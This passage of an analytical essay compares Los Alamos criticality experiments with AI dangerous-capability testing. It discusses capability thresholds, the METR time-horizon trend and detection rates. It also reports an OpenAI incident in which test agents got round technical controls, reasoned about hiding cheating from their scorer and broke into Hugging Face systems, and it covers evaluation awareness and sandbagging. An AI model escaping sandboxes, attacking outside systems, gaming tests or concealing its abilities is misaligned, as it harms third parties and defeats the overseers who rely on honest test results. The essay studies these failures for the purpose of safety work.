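OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. It argues that capable agents can now work around technical controls and take dangerous actions that nobody ordered, and that other developers' models, including ones anyone can download, will soon be able to do the same. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* concluded from this that the whole industry needs stronger safety and security standards.

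The technical report also offers a more comforting explanation, calling the incident "an outlier scenario involving a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their goals. This combination was less of a coincidence than OpenAI suggests. The test's creators had warned about impossible tasks, OpenAI had trained the model to persist, and its staff had seen the messages twice. The factors also reinforced one another, since impossible tasks kept persistent agents working and gave them a reason to look for help. The disclosures from Anthropic and Meta, and OpenAI's own lapse in September, fit the description of the incident as a "warning shot" much better than as an outlier.

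Critics objected first to how little OpenAI had told them. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding more detail and that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had avoided journalists' questions the day before. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, had praised OpenAI's cooperation when the news broke, but ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that he also pressed for much more openness. The August report answered much of this complaint. Its 38 pages include details that embarrass the company, such as the advice of 27 June, which OpenAI had left out of its July statement.

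Other critics doubt that OpenAI can fix the problem by itself. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against uncontrolled AI development, told Axios that it would take "more than a unilateral temporary pause" for humans to stay in charge. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that he wants governments to halt the creation of superhuman autonomous systems immediately. The incident supports part of his case, because OpenAI adopted most of its new rules only after its models had harmed another company, and a competitor is free not to adopt them. But in July OpenAI had left out several precautions that it already knew how to take, so the failure provides little evidence about whether better containment could work.

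Politicians reacted within days. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) describes two proposals from 23 July. The AI Kill Switch Act would let federal authorities halt AI models, and a separate bill from six House members would require independent security audits of the most powerful ones. In August, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, and other states asked it to preserve its records.

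The audit bill comes closer to addressing what went wrong than the kill-switch bill. OpenAI's staff could have stopped the test at any time from 27 June, and a federal official with a kill switch would have known less than they did. An auditor who asked in June which safeguards covered internal tests would have learned that nobody was monitoring the models' reasoning in ExploitGym.

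## Whether the distance to a dangerous AI capability can be measured from below

Developers run tests like ExploitGym to find out how close a model is to being dangerous. The physicists at Los Alamos had an advantage in measuring how close they were to criticality, because 1/M falls to zero at the critical point whatever the material. An equivalent for AI would be a number that developers could measure while a model was still safe, that changed steadily as models improved, and that had a known value at the point of danger. Developers have numbers that change fairly steadily, but for most dangerous capabilities nobody knows which value marks the point of danger.

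### Thresholds and the rules for retesting

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has said that it needs stronger safeguards or must stop. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which covers the company's Claude models, sets four in the version that took effect in July:

- A model can significantly help someone with a basic technical background make or obtain a known kind of chemical or biological weapon.
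- A model can stand in for one of the few hundred leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new kind of weapon.
- AI systems have enough access and independence that they could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely.
- Models can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI has helped to double the pace of AI progress.

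The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for each danger it tracks. A model at the High level makes existing routes to severe harm easier, and a model at the Critical level creates new ones. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Below each one, it sets an alert threshold on an early-warning test so that staff learn about a model before it reaches that level.

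An early-warning test works only if staff repeat it before a model can advance from the alert level to the threshold. All three companies once had a numerical rule for when to repeat it, based on effective compute, which is the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in efficiency. If a company uses three times as much computing power and its algorithms are three times as efficient, effective compute grows ninefold.

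| | Original rule | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Retest after a fourfold increase or three months of other improvements; leave a sixfold buffer below the threshold | In October 2024 the three months became six and the buffer went; the July 2026 policy has neither rule |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Retest after a twofold increase | Absent from the April 2025 framework |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Aim to retest after a sixfold increase or three months of fine-tuning | Absent from the 2025 versions |

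Anthropic's buffer was larger than the growth it allowed between tests. A model that only just avoided setting off the warning was a factor of six short of the threshold in effective compute, so it could train on four times as much before the next test and still be a factor of 1.5 short. The Pajarito rule that no step could cut 1/M by more than half had the same purpose, but the crew could measure what each step did. Anthropic had no comparable measurement to support its factor of six. When it dropped the buffer, it explained that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be.

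Anthropic also had a practical reason for testing less often. The three-month schedule had pushed its teams to test frequently when they could have been improving the tests or running more thorough ones. For a while the company relied on a broader judgement instead. The 2025 edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed it to release a model with existing safeguards if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

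The current policy does not limit how much further Anthropic may train a model before testing it again. The company publishes a risk report every three to six months and adds a separate analysis when it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than earlier ones. The time between reports is a poor guide to how much models have advanced if the pace of progress changes. In an example in the policy, effective compute grows ninefold in an ordinary year and 81-fold in a year when progress is twice as fast. At those rates, effective compute would grow threefold in six months of ordinary progress and ninefold in six months of doubled progress, which is more than the old buffer allowed. The extra analyses should catch some of this growth, but only if staff notice that a model is significantly more capable.

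The consequences of crossing a threshold have also changed. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic originally committed to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. When Anthropic (2026) rewrote the policy in February, it turned the strictest protections into recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It still promises to delay in some cases, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors. It argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. That may be right, but an accurate measurement is now less useful because the company has promised to do less in response.

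### How far the time-horizon trend extends

The best candidate for a number with a steady trend comes from METR, the evaluation organisation that examined OpenAI's models after the July incident. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, then gives the same tasks to AI models. Models usually succeed on tasks that take people a few minutes and fail more often as the tasks get longer. METR fits a curve to these results to find the model's time horizon, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

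In March 2025 the best time horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. *METR time horizons*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, gives the same rate for recent models and about threefold growth a year before 2024.

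The two rates make it possible to check how accurate a forecast from March 2025 would have been. Each calculation starts at one hour and runs for 20 months.

| | Growth per year | Time horizon in November 2026 | When it reaches 27 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast at the older rate | 3-fold | 6 hours | March 2028 |
| Forecast at the newer rate | 10-fold | 46 hours | August 2026 |
| Reported by METR | about 7-fold | 27 hours | November 2026 |

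The forecast at the newer rate is quite good. It is too high by a factor of 1.7, but the horizon grew 27-fold, and the date is off by only three months. The forecast at the older rate is 16 months late. This error is dangerous because anyone who relied on the forecast would have expected far more time to prepare than they had. In March 2025 it was hard to know which rate to use, since the newer one rested on about a year of data.

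People who thought carefully about the trend also had trouble predicting when growth would slow. The LessWrong post forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. METR's November figure doesn't show one yet, though 2027 is still to come.

The figures in the table aren't entirely comparable, because the tasks changed over time. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) notes that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. That is far short of a 27-hour horizon, so METR had to build longer tasks.

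The trend also covers only some kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those fields automatically, which makes it much easier to train models by reinforcement learning. Epoch AI warns that other skills may not have sped up in the same way, and METR's results suggest the same. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

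Progress in hacking may well follow the time-horizon trend, because a computer can check whether an attack on a piece of software works. Only slow laboratory experiments can show whether a new biological agent would work, so the trend is a much weaker guide to biological risk. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes people for treating a chart about software engineering as evidence that AI will soon replace a large share of office workers. Using the chart to forecast biological risk would be a similar leap.

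Even a perfect forecast of the time horizon would leave the main problem unsolved, because nobody knows how long a horizon a model needs to do serious damage. Suppose an attack would take a skilled person a week, or 40 hours. At the current rate, models will reach that horizon in two months. If the attack would take a month, or about 170 hours, they will get there in nine or ten months, and if it would take a year, in about 22 months.

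METR also chose the 50 percent success rate, which may not be the right threshold for judging danger. An attacker who can try repeatedly needs a much lower rate. A model that succeeds in one attempt in 20 has a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts. Other crimes would allow only one attempt, and for those even a 50 percent success rate might deter most people.

### Smooth progress and sudden abilities

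The multiplication factor k has a definite scale, so a physicist can say how much reactivity lies between 0.90 and 0.95. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability works like this. A higher score on a good test usually means a better model, so tests can rank models, but they can't show how much better one model is than another, because a gain of five points might be trivial in one part of the scale and enormous in another. Lewis points out that for something like making scientific breakthroughs, the step from never succeeding to occasionally succeeding matters more than all later improvement.

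Steady improvement can look like a jump, for example when a task has 100 steps and a model must get every one right.

| Reliability on each step | Chance of finishing the task |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% |
| 98% | 13% |
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |

A tester who counts only finished tasks would see almost no success from a model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time, but would see a capable model at 99 percent. Measuring success at each step would let the tester anticipate that change. METR has used a version of this method on difficult research tasks by giving models credit for the parts they complete.

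Partial credit helps if a model's failures are spread over many steps, but much less if a single step stops every model. Scores would then level off at that step, perhaps for several generations of models, until one got past it and could suddenly do the whole task.

Developers can also run out of tests, because a test is evidence that a model is safe only while the model fails it. Once the model passes, the test no longer sets an upper limit on its capabilities, and the developer needs a harder one. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, another LessWrong post, estimates the cost of adding 50 tasks that each take a person 32 hours. Having two specialists attempt every task would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting the work of inventing the tasks. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, even those tasks will be too short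 within a year.

A test result can also go out of date while the model stays the same. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists several things that could make an existing model more dangerous, including better tools and workflows, more computing power for each answer, extra training for a particular purpose, and more practice by the user. Anthropic's earlier policies required a new test after several months of such improvements, even if effective compute had not grown, but the current policy no longer contains that rule. The 2023 version also told testers to use the equivalent of 1 percent of the training compute to get the best performance out of a model. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced that figure with a more general requirement to match the effort that likely attackers would make, which is the right aim but much harder for an outsider to check.

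### The biology threshold

These problems occur together in the thresholds for biological weapons, because nobody can test the dangerous ability directly. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released a model in two forms. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply to use Mythos.

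Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher biology threshold, which covers new kinds of weapon. In September it had judged the previous version, Mythos 5.1, to be past the lower threshold but short of the higher one, a conclusion it held "with some uncertainty" (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026).

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the November evidence, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes an exercise in which participants used Mythos 5.2 to help write technical reports on either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Yet no report has ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic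 described "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing research that was only loosely relevant or treating small variations on existing work as new.

The estimated time saved nearly doubled from one model to the next, which looks like a rapid approach to the threshold, but the feasibility scores suggest that the model is still far from replacing a leading specialist. Neither measure can be plotted against a known end point, because nobody has established what a specialist would score on either.

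The estimates of time saved are also uncertain, because they rest on what graders and participants believed would have happened without the model. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend measuring this instead, by having some people do the task alone, some do it with AI, and the AI do it by itself. They want such studies large enough to have a 95 percent chance of detecting the smallest worrying effect, since missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm.

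Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, and saw little chance that such a modest improvement would have done so. But he asked what result would have counted as crossing it. He expects that someone will eventually find a way around the models' current weaknesses and cause a step change, and he is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance".

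He has good grounds for the doubt. If poor judgement is holding the model back, its feasibility scores could stay low for several versions and then rise quickly, like the scores on a task with one impossible step. Better software around the model could also raise the results of a model that had already passed its review. Participants in the exercise reported significant trouble with that software, which Anthropic did not necessarily attribute to the model itself.

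Anthropic could answer part of the objection by publishing beforehand which result would lead it to declare the threshold crossed. This would stop the standard from drifting upwards as each new model scored a little higher than the last, though it would not make the test better at predicting a jump. Anthropic concedes in its policy that it cannot yet say very specifically in advance which evaluations will settle the matter.

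Deciding late that a model has crossed the higher threshold might do less harm than the word "threshold" suggests. Anthropic's main plan for such a model is to extend protections at least as strong as its current ones to a wider range of biological work. Fable already has strong safeguards, so the greatest risk would come from biological work they don't yet cover and from approved users of Mythos.

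Because the tests use safe tasks in place of dangerous ones, someone also has to show that performance on the first predicts performance on the second. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest checking this first on other safe tasks of a similar kind. They give an R² above 0.25 as an example of an acceptable result, meaning that the stand-in accounts for more than a quarter of the variation in results. This is a low bar, since at exactly 0.25 the typical error is only about 13 percent smaller than if the tester guessed the average every time.

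The same paper proposes forecasting a new model's uplift, meaning how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than without it. Researchers would measure uplift for several existing models and fit an equation that predicts it from the models' scores on ordinary benchmarks. They could then estimate a new model's uplift in an afternoon and save the months-long human studies for spot checks and worrying forecasts. This is a sensible way to use scarce data, but each human study covers few models, and an equation with several benchmarks can fit a handful of models well by chance. The equation would also miss any new ability that did not show up in the benchmarks.

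### A threshold with a number attached

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is more precise than its threshold for biology because it includes a doubling in the pace of progress, but it is still hard to tell when a model has crossed it. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its models' effect on its own research was in line with existing trends, and that outside testing by METR was consistent with this. About two months later, in the filing for its stock market listing, it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

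That same week METR published the results of a much deeper investigation inside the company. Its main finding, as summarised in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), was that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase. The uncertainty range was about 1.3 to 3 times the old rate.

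Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, concluded from the public version of the findings that Anthropic had already crossed the line (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Mowshowitz also objected to Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it. The range of 1.3 to 3 doesn't settle the disagreement, because it includes values on both sides of the threshold of 2.

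The baseline matters too. Anthropic compares the current pace with the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much to the research, measured over at least three generations of models. METR's baseline runs up to October 2025, when AI may already have been helping. If so, the increase over progress without AI is larger than METR's figure, which favours Cotra's reading. But Anthropic's baseline is the pace of the fastest such period, which could be higher than METR's average, and that would favour the company.

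Few outsiders can settle the question. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. When Anthropic revised the definition of the threshold in July, it admitted that the definition had "proven difficult to operationalize".

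There is disagreement about whether the company has already crossed the line, despite employee-level access to its records and a numerical definition of the line. Predicting the crossing from outside, several months ahead, would have been much harder.

### A formal model of late detection

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, made an early attempt to calculate how late such tests are likely to be. They treat danger as a single scale, with tests at every level. The tests are imperfect, so a model may have a dangerous ability that no test reveals. The tester estimates the model's level of danger as the highest level at which a test has detected a dangerous ability.

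If the model's true level is y, the probability that the estimate is no higher than some lower level a is

P = e^(−k(y − a))

where k is the sensitivity of the tests. A high k means that the tests rarely miss an ability just below the model's true level. If sensitivity varies along the scale, the area under the sensitivity curve between a and y takes the place of k(y − a).

The model assumes that no test gives a false alarm, so the estimate is never too high. High on the scale, the average shortfall is about 1/k, where k is the sensitivity of the tests. Bova and colleagues compare two sets of tests on a scale from 0 to 10, with the danger threshold at 5. Their results correspond to sensitivities of 2 and 0.5. For an AI system exactly at the threshold, the formula gives an average estimate of 4.5 with the more sensitive tests and 3.2 with the less sensitive ones.

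| | Chance of never detecting the crossing, sensitive tests | Chance of never detecting it, weaker tests |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity constant along the scale | almost none | 8% |
| Sensitivity falls to 0.1 above level 6 | about 10% | 40% |
| The same fall, with the threshold placed higher up the scale | more than 80% | more than 80% |

Tests of abilities below the threshold, even good ones, do little to show that a system has passed it. If there are few tests just above the threshold, developers who miss the crossing at first are less likely to catch it later. They may easily end up with too few, because tests of abilities that no model yet has are expensive to build and give no results for a while.

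The opposite mistake is to spend all the money on tests at the threshold. Developers would then learn little about how models were approaching it, and might take the lack of results as evidence that the danger was far off. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the money between tests close to what current models can do and tests of more severe dangers. They also suggest that testers write down in advance what results they would expect if their current estimate were right, and what results if it were too low.

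In this model, a test cannot detect that a system has crossed the threshold until it has done so. An early warning therefore requires an alert level set some distance, or buffer, below the threshold. The formula gives a buffer of about 3/k for a 95 percent chance that the alert goes off before the system reaches the threshold. That is 1.5 units for the sensitive tests, which is practical, but 6 units for the weaker tests, which is more than the entire distance from zero to the threshold. No buffer that fits within that distance can make up for tests that weak, and choosing a sensible buffer requires some idea of k.

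Bova and colleagues found it hard to infer k from published evaluations by METR and Apollo Research, another AI safety organisation. They also expect their stronger assumptions to fail in practice, because real dangers do not lie on one scale and several moderate abilities may be worse in combination than a single severe one. The regression that Vaccaro and colleagues proposed in January 2026 addresses the forecasting that this model leaves out, but it also still lacks measurements. Anthropic has moved away from fixed buffers and now relies on written arguments about risk.

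### Models that recognise a test

These methods all assume that a model does its best during the test. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it may be under test. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases.

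An alignment evaluation examines how a model chooses to behave, so its results can mislead if the model behaves well only because it suspects a test. This suspicion is less of a problem for a test of ability, because a model that recognises the test may still try as hard as it can. But the test will underestimate the model's ability if the model deliberately does worse, which researchers call sandbagging.

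If a model randomly concealed its ability in half of the tests, k in Bova and colleagues' formula would halve and the average shortfall would double. The tester could make up for that by running twice as many tests. But if the model concealed one particular ability every time, k would be zero for that ability, and running more tests of the same kind would not help. Such a model would be harder to catch than Wilson's dead neutron counter, because it would still produce believable scores on tests of its other abilities.

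METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how METR checked GPT-5 for deliberate underperformance before OpenAI released it. METR used AI to review the reasoning that GPT-5 wrote out during the tests, and it asked OpenAI a list of questions about whether anything might make the results misleading. METR concluded that deliberate underperformance was unlikely. The review also found many cases of cheating, which makes a model look more capable than it is.

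Those checks depend on the model's written reasoning fairly reflecting how it reached its answers, and on the developer answering truthfully. METR expected that extending the checks to more capable models would take considerable work.

By the start of September 2026, Anthropic had raised its estimate of alignment risk from "very low" to "low". The company attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests, so the warning came from accidents that had already happened.

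## Where the comparison between criticality experiments and AI tests holds and where it fails

In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) studies the whole effort to build the bomb for insights that could help people developing AI. The criticality experiments are a narrower but closer precedent for AI testing, because the experimenters approached a danger in order to measure it. Their work shares at least four features with the AI tests of 2026, though each similarity has a counterexample.

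### What the two kinds of test share

People usually learn more about a danger the closer a test comes to it. The 1/M plot is the clearest example, because its forecast of the critical mass becomes more accurate with almost every piece the experimenter adds. ExploitGym's unsolved tasks were similarly useful for judging a new model. But a tester can come very close and learn nothing, as Slotin did when he took a core to the edge of criticality to demonstrate something his group already knew.

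Testers also remove protections that interfere with the measurement. OpenAI had to switch off its classifiers to measure what the models could do, but the measurement didn't require leaving the models' reasoning unmonitored. At Los Alamos, Frisch's lift machines measured critical masses with an emergency shutdown (a scram) attached, and remote control later improved the measurements. Anyone who wants to remove a protection should therefore have to show that keeping it would change the result.

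Warnings often come before an accident, and work resumes after them. Daghlian's death was a warning to Slotin's group. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) says OpenAI missed several chances to spot what its agents were doing. OpenAI later traced the first signs to a training run on 8 May, two months before the models reached Hugging Face. An employee quoted in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) said related incidents had "been happening for a while" inside the company.

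The excursion of February 1951 complicates this pattern. Los Alamos resumed work in the kiva within two days, which was reasonable because nobody would have been in the building if it had happened again. Resuming work is a mistake when the same failure could still harm people. OpenAI restarted ExploitGym on 7 July, when outside companies were still as exposed as before.

Experts also use their own judgement when they should rely on a rule or a measurement. The senior specialist at Chelyabinsk-70 did so when he guessed at the effect of the polyethylene. The restart at OpenAI fits this pattern less well, because the problem was less that the leaders of the response were overconfident than that their colleagues had not told them enough about the agents' messages.

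### The threshold, the subject and the barrier

A criticality experiment measures the same quantity that makes it dangerous, because the neutron count and the danger to the experimenter both rise with k. ExploitGym measured how well a model could break into software, but the danger in July came from what the models were inclined to do with that skill. Skill and inclination can vary separately, because OpenAI's customer set-up made the same models far less likely to attack outside systems even though they had not been retrained. A model's score is therefore a poor guide to how risky the test is to run.

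The critical point is also a physical fact that anyone with a neutron source and a counter can look for, whereas a capability threshold is set by a company, which can change it. Informed people disagree about whether Anthropic's models have crossed one. AI developers do have the advantage that a model that crosses a threshold does nothing until someone runs it, while an assembly that goes prompt critical irradiates everyone nearby at once. A developer that finds out late may still be able to restrict access to the model.

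Uranium can't recognise a test, but the instruments around it can give false readings. McLaughlin and colleagues describe a November 1958 accident at the National Reactor Testing Station in which a detector lost voltage as the number of neutrons rose, so its reading fell while the real power climbed. The automatic controls then pulled the control rods out further, and every fuel element partly melted. A detector with different wiring would have exposed the fault.

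A model could be harder to catch because it may recognise both the first test and the second. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that models increasingly cheat and learn when someone is evaluating them. But Scott Alexander points out in his blog Astral Codex Ten that the agents in July took few steps to hide their cheating from people, although they reasoned about how to hide it from the program that scored them.

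The barriers differ even more. The quarter mile at Pajarito weakened the radiation by the same factor whatever the crew had built, and no assembly could get around it. A sandbox is software, and ExploitGym tested the ability to find flaws in software, so the better a model did on the test, the less anyone could trust the sandbox to contain it. The same problem arises when a model that is good at hacking takes a biology test, because it could still use that skill against the sandbox.

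Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who has audited systems of the kind used in nuclear plants, told Booth that sandboxes are "notoriously insecure". Nuclear plants often use an air gap, which physically cuts a system off from the internet. An air gap is the closest equivalent in AI testing to keeping people at a distance from a criticality experiment, because a model can't exploit a flaw in a connection that doesn't exist. In July, OpenAI's models could still reach a service that supplied software packages, so Khlaaf did not consider their environment truly sealed.

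An air gap has limits too. People have to carry results out, and a model that always stays sealed off is of little use. Chan doubts that any box will be secure against something much smarter than its builders. Still, an imperfect box can help, and one with no outside connection would have been much harder to leave in July.

### Why a metal assembly limits its own accident

When a burst of fissions heats a metal core, the metal expands. Neutrons then escape more easily, and k falls. In the simplest model of this process, which McLaughlin and colleagues set out, reactivity drops in proportion to the energy already released:

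Δk(t) = Δk₀ − bE(t)

Here Δk₀ is the starting reactivity, E(t) is the energy released by time t, and b is a constant for the assembly. Suppose a core starts 10 cents above prompt critical. Power climbs until the heat has lowered the reactivity by 10 cents, then begins to fall. Fissions that occur as power falls lower the reactivity by another 10 cents, which leaves the core 10 cents below prompt critical and ends the spike. The energy in the spike is therefore twice the starting excess over prompt critical, divided by b.

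Lady Godiva lost about 0.43 cents of reactivity for each degree Celsius of warming. (The printed figure lacks the minus sign in its exponent.) By this rule, a burst that began 10 cents above prompt critical would warm the sphere by about 47°C and then stop without anyone intervening.

The rule works only for small bursts. From 4 or 5 cents above prompt critical, power rises so quickly that the metal can't expand in time. The energy released then grows with the square of the excess and eventually with its cube. Lady Godiva's two accidents show the difference. The middle column comes from the rule and the heat capacity of uranium.

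| Excess over prompt critical | Fissions by the simple rule | Fissions in the accident |
|---|---|---|
| 15 cents (1954) | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ | 5.6 × 10¹⁶ |
| 21 cents (1957) | 1.9 × 10¹⁶ | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ |

A much larger excursion would blow the assembly apart, which would also end the reaction. The 10¹⁹ fissions that Los Alamos took as its worst case would release about as much energy as 75 kilograms of TNT. That could wreck the building but would not endanger a town.

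Even people who understood these limits could overlook a way an accident might cause damage. The SPERT experiments tested how small water-cooled reactors behaved when their power rose suddenly. In one test, the core released about as much energy as the experimenters had predicted, but about 15 milliseconds later an unforeseen pulse of steam pressure destroyed it.

McLaughlin and colleagues describe 60 criticality accidents between 1945 and 1999 that killed 21 people. Each death was a serious loss, but none of the accidents came close to ending the work or harming a whole population. After two physicists died, Los Alamos was able to change its methods and continue. Hugh Paxton recalls in the foreword that during the first accidental burst under remote control, the operator cried "a disaster!" It was not one, because the operator was a quarter mile away.

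A chain reaction heats the metal, which expands and makes further fission harder. Computer networks have no equivalent limit. An intruder who obtains one password can often use it to reach the next machine, so early success makes later success easier. Three things outside this process limited the harm in July. Hugging Face's staff noticed the intrusion, the agents were only trying to pass a test, and they were running on computers that OpenAI could switch off. Alexander notes that the agents never discussed copying themselves to hardware that nobody was watching. If they had copied themselves there, switching off OpenAI's computers would have done little to stop them.

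OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls the intrusion the most severe activity of its kind that the company has found from its models. The intrusion's immediate consequences were limited, as Booth writes, but similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse. People would still be able to investigate such harm and change their methods, but they might lose that ability if a failed test gave a model lasting control of its own computers or released a weapon that nobody could contain.

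Many of Pajarito's safety measures came from accidents. The rules about working alone followed Daghlian's death, remote control followed Slotin's, and the requirement that a scram must never raise reactivity followed the excursion of 1951. If the first bad failure in AI testing can't be undone, a rule written afterward would come too late. Precautions that don't depend on a previous accident, such as moving people away beforehand or assuming that an unmeasured system is critical, remain useful.

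The acceptable failure rate also changes. Pajarito had one accidental excursion for about every 8,000 starts, which was tolerable with the building empty. If AI tests risked an irreversible failure at that rate, 1,000 tests would carry a 12 percent chance of at least one. A developer could not safely rely on experience to show that the rate was lower. Being 95 percent confident that it was below one in 8,000 would require about 24,000 tests without a failure, and each test would risk an irreversible one.

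### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

The Manhattan Project faced one danger of this kind. At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that a fission bomb might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. If the fusion released enough heat to sustain itself, the reaction could spread through the atmosphere. Oppenheimer took the question to Arthur Compton, who led the project's work in Chicago. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* recounts that the two men also considered whether hydrogen in the oceans might fuse.

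The physicists could not approach this danger in steps, because a fire that died out would have given little indication of how close it had come to spreading, and one that spread would have killed everyone. They had to show that ignition was impossible by comparing how fast fusion would heat the air with how fast the hot air would lose energy by radiating X-rays. If the losses were always greater, no fire could sustain itself.

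Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, estimated early on that the probability was very low. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up a fuller calculation in a classified 1946 report, LA-602. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three men estimated it from the size of the nuclei. They also assumed that each fusion released 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), the most the reaction could supply, and that this energy stayed where it could heat more air.

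Even on these assumptions, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin shrank as the air became hotter, to a factor of about 1.6 near 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees. That margin would be uncomfortably small if a bomb could reach that temperature, but nuclear explosions heat the air to only a few million degrees, which is too cool for nitrogen nuclei to overcome their repulsion and fuse at any significant rate.

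The fire would also have needed a large enough volume of hot air, because too much energy would escape from a small one. The three men considered a sphere 57 metres in radius. Heating only its nuclei to 10 MeV would take the complete fission of around 1,000 tonnes of uranium or plutonium. The bomb tested at Trinity in July 1945 fissioned about one kilogram. The report's summary, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, concludes that the bombs would have to "greatly exceed the bombs now under consideration".

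The answer was right, and even a large error in the bomb's energy would not have changed it. In 1940 Frisch and Peierls had been wrong about the critical mass of uranium by a factor of almost 80, but the shortfall here was a factor of about a million. The calculation also assumed that radiation would escape freely, which turned out to be wrong for real explosions. The Trinity fireball was opaque at first and held its heat in, but it was far too cool for this to matter.

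The evidence available before Trinity was weaker than the final report, written in 1946, suggests. Compton recalled that he and Oppenheimer had decided in 1942 that further experiments were necessary to rule out a runaway fusion reaction. Trinity went ahead without any measurement of how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, and a year before the full calculation was written up. The 1946 report itself called further work highly desirable, because its argument was complex and lacked satisfactory experimental support. In the early 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge built an accelerator and made the measurements. They found that fusion was less likely than the report had assumed, which confirmed that its assumption was pessimistic.

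Physicists also had to update the calculation as the weapons changed. Hydrogen bombs were up to a thousand times as powerful as the Trinity bomb, and underwater tests surrounded the bomb with water, which is denser than air and contains more hydrogen, so the fear of ignition continued throughout the test programme. By then physicists could measure fusion in an accelerator, a few nuclei at a time, without risking ignition. Researchers may be able to take the same approach to some AI dangers, if they can test the skills that a catastrophe would require without combining them all.

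In an interview published in Scientific American as *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalled that Compton never saw the calculations that gave reason not to worry about igniting the atmosphere, and that he remained uneasy. Fermi, who did not believe in the danger, offered to take bets on it at Trinity to relieve the tension. Nobody outside the project had any say in whether to take the risk, although everyone would have borne the consequences.

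AI developers have no safety argument as strong as the comparison of energy gains and losses in LA-602. A safety case has the same purpose, but no known law limits what a capable model could do with a given set of tools, so developers can't show that the worst case falls short of catastrophe by a factor of a million. They can make a stronger argument that a model is safe if it has no connection to the outside world than if they only expect it to behave well.

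### Can developers still learn by trial?

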